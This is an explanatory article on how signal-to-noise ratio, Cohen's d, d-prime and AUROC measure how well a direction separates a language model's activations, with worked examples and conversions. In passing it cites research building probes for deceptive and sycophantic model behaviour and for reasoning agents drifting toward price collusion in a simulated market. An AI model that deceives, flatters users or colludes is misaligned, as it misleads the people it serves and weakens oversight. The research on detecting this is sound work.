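# Signal-to-noise ratio and effect size as measures of how well a direction separates a model's activations

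## Activations, directions, and the two uses of a direction

Signal-to-noise ratio, Cohen's d and d-prime are closely related measures of how well a direction in a neural network's activation space separates examples that contain a concept from examples that don't. Each measure compares the distance between the two groups with the variation within them. Researchers who study the internals of language models use these scores to choose which layer to examine, to compare classifiers that detect concepts in a model's internal state, and to guess whether a vector will change the model's behaviour. The scores are easy to calculate, but it is harder to say what a high score implies about how the model works.

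### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that in current models is usually several thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it, so the vector after layer ℓ is a running total:

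h_ℓ = h_0 + (the sum of all attention and feed-forward outputs from layers 1 to ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with the picture of the residual stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. For separation scores, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. To get a single activation for a whole text, researchers pick one token or average over several.

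### Collecting examples

Finding a direction for a concept starts with labelled examples, which are easiest to produce from templates. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) fills in sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y" to get statements that are plainly true or plainly false. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) similarly inserts words of praise or criticism into one-line film reviews.

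Two sets of text can differ in much besides the concept, though. The usual remedy is the contrastive pair, two texts that match in everything except the concept, so that subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever they share. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like, with A for yes and B for no. The positive text is the question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, accepting correction). The negative text is the same question followed by the other letter. The texts differ in a single token, and the activation comes from that token. Even so, the activations always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour, and Panickssery and colleagues had to look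 for a further clustering by behaviour.

How closely a pair can match depends on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, worked with three concepts. For deception, the instructions at the top of the conversation describe the assistant as honest in one text and deceptive in the other, while the reply, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", is identical in both. They took activations only from the reply because the instructions state the label. For high-stakes situations, the two texts can't be matched this way. One is a request for help designing a park, the other is a request for help with a dam that may fail, and the wording differs throughout. For sycophancy, a geography professor claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples,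 the assistant agrees with a professor who is right, so that agreement alone does not reveal the label.

The choice of token matters too. Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between prompts with true and false statements, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much each swap changed the model's true-or-false answer. Activations over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation had a strong influence, so they used the activations over the punctuation. Activations over the last word sometimes clustered by word, with statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true.

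### From thousands of numbers to one

A direction is a vector w of length 1 in the same space as the activations. The projection of an activation h onto w is their dot product, h·w, which is calculated by multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adding up the results. For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The same calculation in several thousand dimensions still gives one number per example. Every separation score discussed here is computed from two sets of these numbers.

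Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, then coloured ordinary text by the projection of its activations onto that direction. The extreme values fell on recognisably positive and negative words, even in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. They note that this kind of picture can mislead and does not replace a statistical test.

There are three common ways to compute w. Each starts from labeled activations and ends by dividing the result by its length to get a unit vector. Here μ₁ is the average activation of examples with the concept, and μ₀ is the average of those without it.

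The difference in means is

w ∝ μ₁ − μ₀

where ∝ means "equal up to length". Of all unit vectors, this one puts the projected class averages as far apart as possible, whatever the scatter around them. With contrastive pairs, averaging the within-pair differences gives the same vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a version with one pair of prompts, say one about love and one about hate. Panickssery and colleagues moved to hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise that comes with a single one.

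A logistic-regression probe is a classifier that assigns each activation a probability of containing the concept:

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the offset b to make the known labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The direction is then w, and b sets a threshold, which the difference in means alone does not provide.

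The Fisher discriminant, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much examples with the same label vary along each dimension and how those variations go together. This w maximises the ratio of between-class to within-class variance in the projections. Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), and examples of one class have variance 1 along the first dimension and 4 along the second, with no correlation. The recipe then gives (1, 0.25), a vector that leans on the quieter dimension. In real models Σ is often impossible to invert, because there are fewer examples than dimensions, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting.

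Different methods of finding a direction can give different results, though these are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions found by logistic regression and by the difference in means, for two concepts in two models. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity, averaged over layers, was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 in the fourth, which was honesty in a Qwen model.

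### Reading

The first use of a direction is to detect the concept without changing anything in the model. The projection of a new activation onto w serves as a score, and a higher score is stronger evidence that the concept is present.

A common measure of such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Suppose two examples with the concept score 5 and 2, and two without it score 3 and 1. The example with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because it depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits directions found by different methods.

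The figure depends on the test examples as much as on the direction. Researchers normally report it on held-out examples, which played no part in finding the direction, but even these can make a detector look better than it is if they come from the same template as the training examples. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes scored 1.000 on held-out pairs of the kind they were trained on, but the best of the five reached 0.706 on dialogues in which a character has a motive to lie.

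### Pushing and removing

The second use is to change what the model does. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, and letting the later layers carry on from the altered value:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. In the two-dimensional example, α = 3 turns (2, 1) into (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection from 2 to 5. Whether this changes the output depends on how the rest of the network processes the altered vector. Steerability is how much a measured behaviour changes per unit of α.

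In one of the cleaner demonstrations, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a statement followed by "This statement is:" and recorded the gap between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. Then they added the difference in means, at its full length, to the activations of false statements. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the gap for false statements matches the gap for true ones. A direction computed from sentences about cities scored 0.85 on sentences about Spanish vocabulary, and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97 for the opposite change. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, reports 0.88 and 0.98 for the same intervention, so the result does not depend on one group's code.

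Adding a direction changes other behaviours less reliably. In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour. Adding their corrigibility vector raised it from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector, which should have raised the probability, lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

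A claim that a direction "steers" a model is also incomplete unless it names the behaviour, because the effect can depend on which output is measured. Bajwa and Poesio pushed the model's activations along their high-stakes direction by twice the distance between the class averages. When they asked the model whether real conversations were high-stakes, its yes-or-no verdicts shifted by 1.34 on a scale like Marks and Tegmark's. When the model wrote replies under the same push, a second model scored them 2.38 out of ten for high-stakes content, compared with 1.67 without steering.

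Removal is a third operation. It deletes the component of the activation along w and leaves everything perpendicular to w untouched:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

In the example, (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. After removal, every example has the same projection, so that direction no longer distinguishes them. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction changes the output, while removal tests whether the output depended on the amount already present. The reasoning behind removal, from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), is that deleting a property the model uses for a task should make it worse at that task. When Tigges and colleagues deleted the sentiment direction, the model they tested lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

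Any damage to the model could cause a drop like that, so a control is useful. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports removing a positive-to-negative axis from three language models and, as a control, random directions of the same size. Removing the axis lowered sentiment accuracy by up to 37.2 percentage points, while removing a random direction never lowered it by more than 0.88. Unchanged performance is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that it does not prove the model did not use the property, because a redundant copy elsewhere may have compensated.

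### The question a separation score leaves open

Reading with a direction and computing its separation score both require only activations and labels. The score is the gap between the two classes' average projections onto the direction, divided by the spread within each class. Nothing after the chosen layer enters the calculation. For example, deleting every layer above layer 14 of a 32-layer model would not change a score computed from layer 14's activations, even though the model could no longer produce sensible text. Steering and removal work only through those later layers, so the score does not directly measure their effects.

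A direction that separates activations cleanly may also steer the model well. Panickssery and colleagues look for clean separation in plots of their activations when judging whether a dataset will yield an effective vector. Alternatively, the direction that separates best may be the wrong one to push along. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) raised this possibility for truthfulness, and Sadeghi and Becker tested it across three models. A model can also encode a concept cleanly and never use it, so even a perfect separation score may have no bearing on behaviour.

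## How signal-to-noise ratio and Cohen's d are defined and how they convert

A raw gap between two class averages is hard to interpret because the scale of activations varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. Along a typical dimension, a gap of 1 would be ten standard deviations in LLaMA and less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation in Gemma. Dividing the gap by the within-class spread removes the units, so the result can be compared across layers and models.

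### Cohen's d and d-prime

Let m₁ and m₀ be the average projections of examples with and without the concept, s₁ and s₀ the standard deviations of the projections within each class, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of examples. Cohen's d is

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s_pooled

s_pooled² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

The pooled variance is an average of the two class variances in which the larger class counts for more.

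*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses this measure to compare all 28 layers of a reasoning model that sets prices in a simulated market. The two classes are reasoning from 50 rounds that led towards collusion and reasoning from 50 that led towards competition. At each layer, the paper projects activations onto the difference between the class means. The reported results are inconsistent. According to the main text, separation is high in the first and last layers, but according to the appendix it is strongest in layers 12 to 22.

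Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use d-prime, which they call the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √(½(s₁² + s₀²))

d′ weights the two classes' variances equally, whatever the class sizes. If n₁ = n₀, the pooled variance in d also simplifies to the unweighted average of the two variances, so d′ equals |d|. Contrastive pairs always give equal class sizes, so this holds for the 250 pairs per behaviour that Braun and colleagues used.

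When the two groups have unequal numbers of examples, d and d′ can differ a lot. Suppose the gap between the mean projections is 4, and the projections have a standard deviation of 3 for examples with the concept and 1 for those without it. Then d′ = 4/√5 = 1.79. If 90% of the examples contain the concept, the pooled variance is about 8.2 and d is 1.40. If only 10% do, the pooled variance is about 1.8 and d is 2.98. The two distributions are the same in both cases, so d roughly doubles only because the mix of examples changed.

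On held-out examples, a negative d means that the direction points the wrong way. The absolute value in d′ removes this information.

Braun and colleagues plot their projections on an axis rescaled to put the class averages at −1 and +1. The averages are always 2 apart on this axis, so d′ is 2 divided by the within-class standard deviation. For example, if both classes have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. Adding the full difference-in-means vector to an activation moves it by 2 on this axis, which is d′ within-class standard deviations.

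### Where the formulas come from

The ratio is older than either name. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, looked for the weighted sum of four iris measurements that would maximise the difference between two species' averages relative to the standard deviation within species. A weighted sum of measurements is a projection, so Fisher was maximising what psychologists would later call Cohen's d. Earlier statisticians had concentrated on measuring how far apart two populations were. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, described this weighted sum as discriminating between chosen classes "better than any other linear function", with species and the two sexes among his examples of classes.

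The name d-prime (d′) comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s. David Green and John Swets set out the theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. In a detection experiment, a listener decides on each trial whether a faint tone is present in noise. The theory treats the listener's internal response as a number drawn from one of two normal (bell-shaped) distributions, one for noise alone and one for noise plus tone. The value d′ is the distance between the averages of these distributions, measured in standard deviations.

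Experimenters can't observe the internal response, so they infer d′ from the answers. They calculate d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. A listener who reports a tone on 84% of the trials with one and 16% of the trials without one has a d′ of about 2. Subtracting the second term separates sensitivity from a general readiness to say yes. Researchers studying a neural network have the projections themselves and can calculate d′ directly. They can still use the hit-rate formula for a published detector whose projections are unavailable, provided that the two distributions are roughly normal with equal spread.

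Jacob Cohen's d comes from planning psychology experiments. His *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, first published in 1969, helps researchers work out how many participants they need to detect an effect. This requires a measure of the effect's size that doesn't depend on the units of a particular questionnaire or test.

A fourth version comes from genetics. Golub, Slonim and colleagues (1999), in *Molecular classification of cancer*, used the activity of genes to distinguish two kinds of acute leukaemia. They scored each gene by

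(m₁ − m₀) / (s₁ + s₀)

where the averages and standard deviations are those of the gene's activity in each kind of leukaemia. Later work on gene expression calls this the signal-to-noise ratio. It adds the two standard deviations instead of averaging the variances, so for classes with equal spread it is half of d. It also treats each gene separately, which in a neural network would mean scoring one entry of the activation vector at a time and ignoring how the entries vary together.

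### The highest score that any direction can reach

The formula for d can be rewritten for an arbitrary direction w. Let Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference in means and Σ the within-class covariance. The average projection of a class is the projection of its average activation, so the gap is w·Δμ. The variance of the projections within a class is wᵀΣw. Therefore

d² = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Doubling the length of w multiplies the top and the bottom by four and leaves d² unchanged, so only the direction matters.

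To find the maximum, substitute u = Σ^(1/2)w and v = Σ^(−1/2)Δμ, assuming that Σ has an inverse. Then w·Δμ = u·v and wᵀΣw = |u|². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (u·v)² can't exceed |u|²|v|², so

d² ≤ |v|² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ

The two sides are equal when u points along v, which means w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, the Fisher discriminant. The right side is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two class averages. Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of the spread in each direction, so a difference along a direction with little spread counts for more than an equal difference along one with more spread.

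In the earlier example, the class averages differ by (1, 1) and the within-class variances are 1 and 4. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.25, so no direction can have a d above 1.12. The Fisher discriminant, (1, 0.25), reaches that value. The difference in means, (1, 1), has d² = 2²/(1 + 4) = 0.8, or d = 0.89. This is lower than the d of 1 for the first dimension alone, because the difference in means gives the noisier second dimension as much weight as the first.

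When the dimensions vary independently within each class, as they do here, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the dimensions' squared d values, so many weak signals can add up to a strong one. For example, one hundred independent dimensions with d = 0.3 each give a combined d of 3, although classifying by any one of them is barely better than guessing.

A dimension that doesn't separate the classes by itself can still improve separation if it is correlated with one that does. Suppose the classes differ by 1 along the first dimension and not at all along the second. Within each class, both dimensions have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The difference-in-means direction is (1, 0), with d = 1. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8), with d = 1.67. Its d is higher because subtracting part of the second dimension cancels some of the noise it shares with the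 first.

The gap between the two directions matters for steering research because d′ along the difference in means can understate how separable the classes are. The difference in means gives the largest possible d′ only in special cases, the simplest being when the activations vary equally in all directions within each class. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis extending the work by Braun and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two clouds of activations that overlap heavily along the difference in means but that a straight boundary at another angle separates fairly well. Braun therefore also measured separation along the Fisher discriminant and along the direction of a logistic-regression probe.

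### Converting between the measures

If the projections in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, d determines all the other common measures. In the formulas below, Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept has a larger projection than a random example without it. The first projection minus the second has mean m₁ − m₀ and variance 2s², because the variances of independent quantities add. This difference is therefore positive with probability Φ(d/√2).

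A threshold halfway between the two averages is d/2 standard deviations from each, so its accuracy on each class is Φ(d/2). The two bell curves cross at this threshold, so their shared area is 2Φ(−d/2). Braun calls that area the overlap coefficient and uses it alongside AUROC.

If the classes are also the same size, each class average lies (m₁ − m₀)/2 from the overall average, so the variance between classes is (m₁ − m₀)²/4. The variance within classes is s², so the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is d²/4. The variance explained, which is the between-class share of the total, is d²/(d² + 4). Qiao and Meister (2020), in *Factorized linear discriminant analysis and its application in computational biology*, use the between-to-within ratio as the signal-to-noise ratio of a single axis, and calculate it for axes that separate types of fly neuron by gene activity.

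The table gives each conversion for equal-variance normal classes of equal size.

| Measure | Definition | From d | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher ratio | (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²) | d²/2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Golub score | (m₁ − m₀) / (s₁ + s₀) | d/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Between-to-within ratio | between-class variance / within-class variance | d²/4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
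| Variance explained | between-class variance / total variance | d²/(d² + 4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | chance that a random example with the concept scores higher | Φ(d/√2) | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Midpoint accuracy | share of examples on the correct side of the midpoint | Φ(d/2) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Overlap coefficient | area shared by the two curves | 2Φ(−d/2) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

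The term "signal-to-noise ratio" is ambiguous on its own. For a single pair of classes with d = 3, it could be 1.5 by the Golub formula, 2.25 as a between-to-within ratio, 3 as d itself, 4.5 as a Fisher ratio or 9 as d². Doubling the gap between the classes doubles the unsquared versions and quadruples the squared ones. Some authors also measure noise differently, for example as variation over the whole activation space or on unrelated text, and then the ratio can't be converted from d.

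The share of variance explained also depends on class balance. If a fraction π of the examples contain the concept, the factor of 1/4 becomes π(1 − π). With d = 2, the share is 50% when the classes are the same size and 26% when one example in ten contains the concept, although AUROC is the same in both cases.

### A worked example

Suppose that five examples with the concept have projections of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and that five without it have projections of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The averages are 5 and 2, so the gap is 3. In each class the squared deviations from the average add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, and dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 2.5. The pooled standard deviation is √2.5 = 1.58, and

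d = 3 / 1.58 = 1.90

There are 25 ways to pair an example with the concept and one without it. The example with the concept at 3 is higher than three of the examples without it and ties with one, which counts as half, so it scores 3.5 points. The example at 4 scores 4.5 points, and the remaining three score 5 points each. The total is 23 out of 25, so the observed AUROC is 0.92. The conversion gives Φ(1.90/√2) = 0.91, which is close considering that the ten numbers are evenly spaced rather than normally distributed.

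The other conversions are less exact here. Eight of the ten examples fall on the correct side of the midpoint, 3.5, so the accuracy is 0.80, compared with a predicted 0.83. The observed share of variance explained is 22.5/42.5 = 0.53, while the formula gives 0.47.

That last mismatch comes entirely from the divisor. The share of variance uses sums of squares, whereas the calculation of d divided by n − 1. Dividing by n = 5 instead gives a variance of 2 and a d of 2.12, and the formula then gives 0.53. NumPy's standard deviation function divides by n by default, while PyTorch's divides by n − 1. The choice changes d by only 0.2% with 250 examples per class, but by 12% with five.

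### Comparing directions after AUROC reaches 1

AUROC can't exceed 1, and it approaches 1 quickly as d increases. Under the normal model, it is 0.998 at d = 4 and 0.99999 at d = 6. With 50 examples in each class, there are 2,500 pairs with one example from each class. On average, about six of these pairs are in the wrong order at d = 4, and 0.03 at d = 6. Almost every sample of this size therefore has an AUROC of exactly 1, whether d is 6 or 10.

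This makes AUROC useless for ranking very good separators, such as the three deception probes that tied at 1.000 in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments. Cohen's d has no upper limit, so it can still rank them. The difference between a d of 6 and a d of 10 also matters in practice. With the threshold at the midpoint, each class average is 3 standard deviations from it when d is 6 and 5 when d is 10. If a new kind of text moved all the projections 3 standard deviations towards one side, half of one class would fall on the wrong side of the threshold when d is 6, compared with about 2% when d is 10.

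However, a very high d doesn't establish that the error rate is correspondingly tiny. The conversion from d = 6 to an AUROC of 0.99999 relies on the far tails of a normal distribution, and a sample of 50 examples contains almost no evidence about those tails. The value of d also has to come from held-out examples, because a direction fitted in thousands of dimensions can separate its own training data even when the two classes don't differ.

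### Small, medium and large

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these as rough conventions for behavioural research when nothing better was available, and he warned that what counts as small, medium or large depends on the field and the research method. As one example of a large effect, he gave the difference in height between 13-year-old and 18-year-old girls.

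Cohen's labels for effect sizes don't apply to activations. A "large" d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71 and a midpoint accuracy of 66%, so a detector with that score would misclassify about one example in three. A difference of that size may be an important finding in psychology, where researchers have to take people as they are. An interpretability researcher writes the two sets of text, often so that they differ in almost nothing except the concept, and then picks a direction because it separates them. Much larger values of d are normal under those conditions, and they don't mean the concept is more important to the model.

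Cohen's d also depends on whether activations are averaged over tokens. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* averages them over all the tokens in each reasoning passage, and the passages are thousands of tokens long. Averaging preserves the gap between the class means but reduces the variation within each class. If the noise at each token were independent, averaging 100 tokens would multiply d by ten. In practice, noise at neighbouring tokens is correlated, so the increase is smaller, but d from averaged activations is still not comparable with d from single tokens. Comparing d with that of another direction or layer, measured on the same examples in the same way, is more informative than using Cohen's labels.

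### When the conversions fail

Real projections may not be normally distributed or have the same spread in both classes. Braun compared d′ with AUROC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two classes' cumulative distributions, and found them significantly correlated across his 36 datasets. Datasets with a higher d′ therefore tend to score as better separated on the other measures too, but this doesn't guarantee that the formula gives the right value for any one dataset.

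If both classes are normal, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2) even when their variances differ, because the difference between two random examples, one from each class, has variance s₁² + s₀². In the example with a gap of 4 and standard deviations of 3 and 1, this gives 0.90. The formula does not hold for the pooled version of d when the classes also differ in size. Substituting its two values from that example, 1.40 and 2.98, would give AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.98 for the same pair of distributions.

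Midpoint accuracy does change. With the threshold 2 units from each average, 75% of the widely spread class and 98% of the narrow class fall on the correct side. The mean accuracy is 86%, but the conversion from d′ predicts 81%. The Golub score, 4/(3 + 1) = 1, is more helpful here. It means that a threshold can be one standard deviation from both averages, which is 1 unit from the narrow class's average and 3 units from the wide class's. This threshold classifies 84% of each class correctly.

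Skew and outliers are worse, since a few extreme values can dominate the standard deviation. If the highest projection in the ten-number example changes from 7 to 27, the order of the examples stays the same, so AUROC remains 0.92. The gap between the averages grows from 3 to 7, but the variance of the class with the outlier rises from 2.5 to 102.5, so d falls from 1.90 to 0.97. The conversion would then predict an AUROC of 0.75.

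If one class contains two clusters, the AUROC predicted from d′ can be too high or too low. Suppose the examples without the concept centre on 0, half of the examples with it also centre on 0, and the other half centre on 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in every cluster. Then d′ is 1.36 and the predicted AUROC is 0.83. The true value is 0.75, because the direction almost perfectly separates the cluster at 10 from the examples without the concept but can't separate the cluster at 0 from them. If the two clusters centre on 4 and 12 instead, d′ is 2.67 and the predicted AUROC is 0.97, but the true value is about 0.999. Both clusters are far from 0, and the distance between them lowers d′ by increasing the standard deviation of their class.

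In the most extreme case the clusters lie on opposite sides, at −5 and +5. The class averages then coincide, so d is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, even though a rule that flags any projection further than 2.5 from zero would classify about 99% of the examples correctly. Such clusters can arise from the way researchers build their datasets. With the multiple-choice pairs that Panickssery and colleagues used, for example, a direction that partly tracks the answer letter would split each class in two. A histogram of the projections shows such a split, which a single number like d, d′ or AUROC can hide.

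## What is counted as noise

Two papers can report very different signal-to-noise ratios for the same direction in the same model because they measure noise on different things. The ten projections in the worked example have class averages of 5 and 2 and a within-class standard deviation of 1.58. The table gives their signal-to-noise ratio with four different denominators.

| What counts as noise | Formula | Score |
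|---|---|---|
| Spread within the two classes along the direction | gap / within-class standard deviation | 1.90 |
| Spread of unrelated text along the direction | gap / background standard deviation | 1.00 |
| Spread of the differences within matched pairs | mean difference / standard deviation of the differences | 3.00 |
| Total variance over all dimensions | squared gap / sum of the two classes' total variances | 0.0004 |

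The within-class score is Cohen's d. The other three can't be calculated from the ten numbers alone, so here they assume a background standard deviation of 3, a particular way of matching the examples, and a difference-in-means direction in a space of 4,096 equally noisy dimensions. The right denominator depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

### Unrelated text as the noise

Within-class spread is the right denominator for predicting errors on more examples of the same kind. In a contrastive dataset, though, the class without the concept is a narrow set of texts. A deception dataset might contain only honest answers to a fixed list of questions, but a detector running on a deployed model would also process recipes, code and customer complaints. The projections of this background text can vary far more than those of the honest answers, because the researcher chose the direction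 without using this text.

If the background text in the example averages 2, like the class without the concept, but has a standard deviation of 3, the gap between the classes is still 3. Dividing that gap by the background's standard deviation gives a ratio of 1, down from 1.90.

This becomes a problem when someone has to set a threshold. If all the distributions are normal, a threshold of 5.7 flags 1% of the class without the concept and about a third of the examples with it. To flag only 1% of the background text, the threshold has to rise to 9.0, where it flags just 0.6% of the examples with the concept. The detector is almost useless at that threshold, although d is unchanged.

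The background average also matters, but the ratio leaves it out. If the background text averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio would be an excellent-looking 6, even though half of the background would score above the average example with the concept. A background ratio should therefore come with the background average and a description of the text, since encyclopaedia articles and chat logs could have quite different spreads.

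### Rare concepts

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when it scores well on the right background text. Suppose a direction has d = 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, and the concept appears in one text in 1,000. A threshold that flags 1% of texts without the concept lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The average text with the concept lies 0.67 standard deviations above that threshold, so the detector flags Φ(0.67), or about 75%, of the texts with the concept. Because texts without the concept are far more common, about 93% of all flags are false.

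Of a million texts, 1,000 contain the concept, and the detector catches 750 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 texts. About 7% of its flags are therefore correct (750 of 10,740).

Neither d nor AUROC reveals this problem, because neither depends on how common the concept is when the two classes have equal spread. The false-positive rate has to fall to 0.075%, and d has to rise to about 3.85, for half of the flags to be right while the detector still catches 75% of cases. The increase in d looks modest because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. Real activations may have heavier tails, so a researcher should count false positives on a large sample of ordinary text.

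A wide background further increases the share of flags that are wrong. If the ordinary texts have the same average as the class without the concept but twice its standard deviation, the same threshold flags 12% of them instead of 1%, and about 0.6% of the flags are right.

### Differences within pairs

Contrastive pairs make another denominator possible. A researcher can subtract the projection of one text in each pair from the projection of its partner, and then divide the average of these differences by their standard deviation:

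paired d = mean(δᵢ) / sd(δᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the difference for pair i, from which anything that shifts both projections equally cancels out. If both classes have the same standard deviation s, and ρ is the correlation between partners' projections, the variance of the differences is 2s²(1 − ρ). Therefore

paired d = d / √(2(1 − ρ))

The paired version equals d when ρ = 0.5 and is about 30% smaller when partners are unrelated (ρ = 0). It can be much larger than d when partners are closely matched, reaching 2.2 times d at ρ = 0.9 and five times d at ρ = 0.98.

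The score of 3.00 in the table comes from pairing 3 with 1, 4 with 0, 5 with 2, 6 with 4, and 7 with 3. The differences are 2, 4, 3, 2 and 4, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Pairing the same projections in order, 3 with 0, 4 with 1 and so on, gives a difference of 3 every time. The standard deviation is then zero and paired d is infinite, although the two classes overlap as much as before.

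If the paired differences are normally distributed, Φ(paired d) is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than its partner, while AUROC is the chance that it scores higher than a random text from the other class. In the example, the text with the concept scores higher in all five matched pairs, but AUROC is 0.92. A detector in use scores texts that have no partner, so paired d can't predict how often it will be wrong. Paired d is a better guide to whether a change of wording shifts a model's activations consistently.

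Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, used paired d to find the layers where activations differed most between two forms of a multiple-choice question, one asking for the correct options and the other for the incorrect ones. They gave both forms of each question to two language models, ended each prompt with a token that the models had never seen in training, and took the activation from that token. They then cut each activation into short runs of neighbouring entries, reduced each run to a single projection and calculated its paired d over the questions. A layer's score was the average of its largest absolute d values. The layers that scored at least 80% of the maximum were 11 to 20 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 21 to 40 in GLM-4-9B.

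A high layer score of this kind can't be compared with paired d along one fixed direction, because averaging the largest of many values gives a positive result even if the two forms don't differ. To test for this effect, Gao and colleagues shuffled the labels ten times and recalculated the scores. The shuffled scores stayed low in every layer, so selecting the largest values doesn't by itself explain the peak in the middle layers.

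### Total variance over all dimensions

The denominators so far all measure variation along a single direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, instead use the variation in every dimension of the activations:

SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

‖Δμ‖ is the length of the difference in means. Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and the trace, Tr, is the sum of the variances of all the dimensions. The score is squared, and its denominator is the sum of the two classes' variances, not their average. Across six models and 38 datasets, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability.

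Typical values look tiny to anyone used to Cohen's d. Suppose that activations have p dimensions and that within each class every dimension has the same variance, σ². Each trace is then pσ². Along the difference in means, the gap is ‖Δμ‖ and the standard deviation is σ, so d = ‖Δμ‖/σ. Substituting both gives

SNR = ‖Δμ‖² / (2pσ²) = d² / (2p)

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models, has activations with 4,096 dimensions. An SNR of 0.01 would then give d² = 0.01 × 2 × 4,096 ≈ 82, so d is about 9. The classes would hardly overlap, even though the "noise" is a hundred times the "signal". Nearly all of that noise lies in directions perpendicular to the difference in means, where it doesn't affect the projections.

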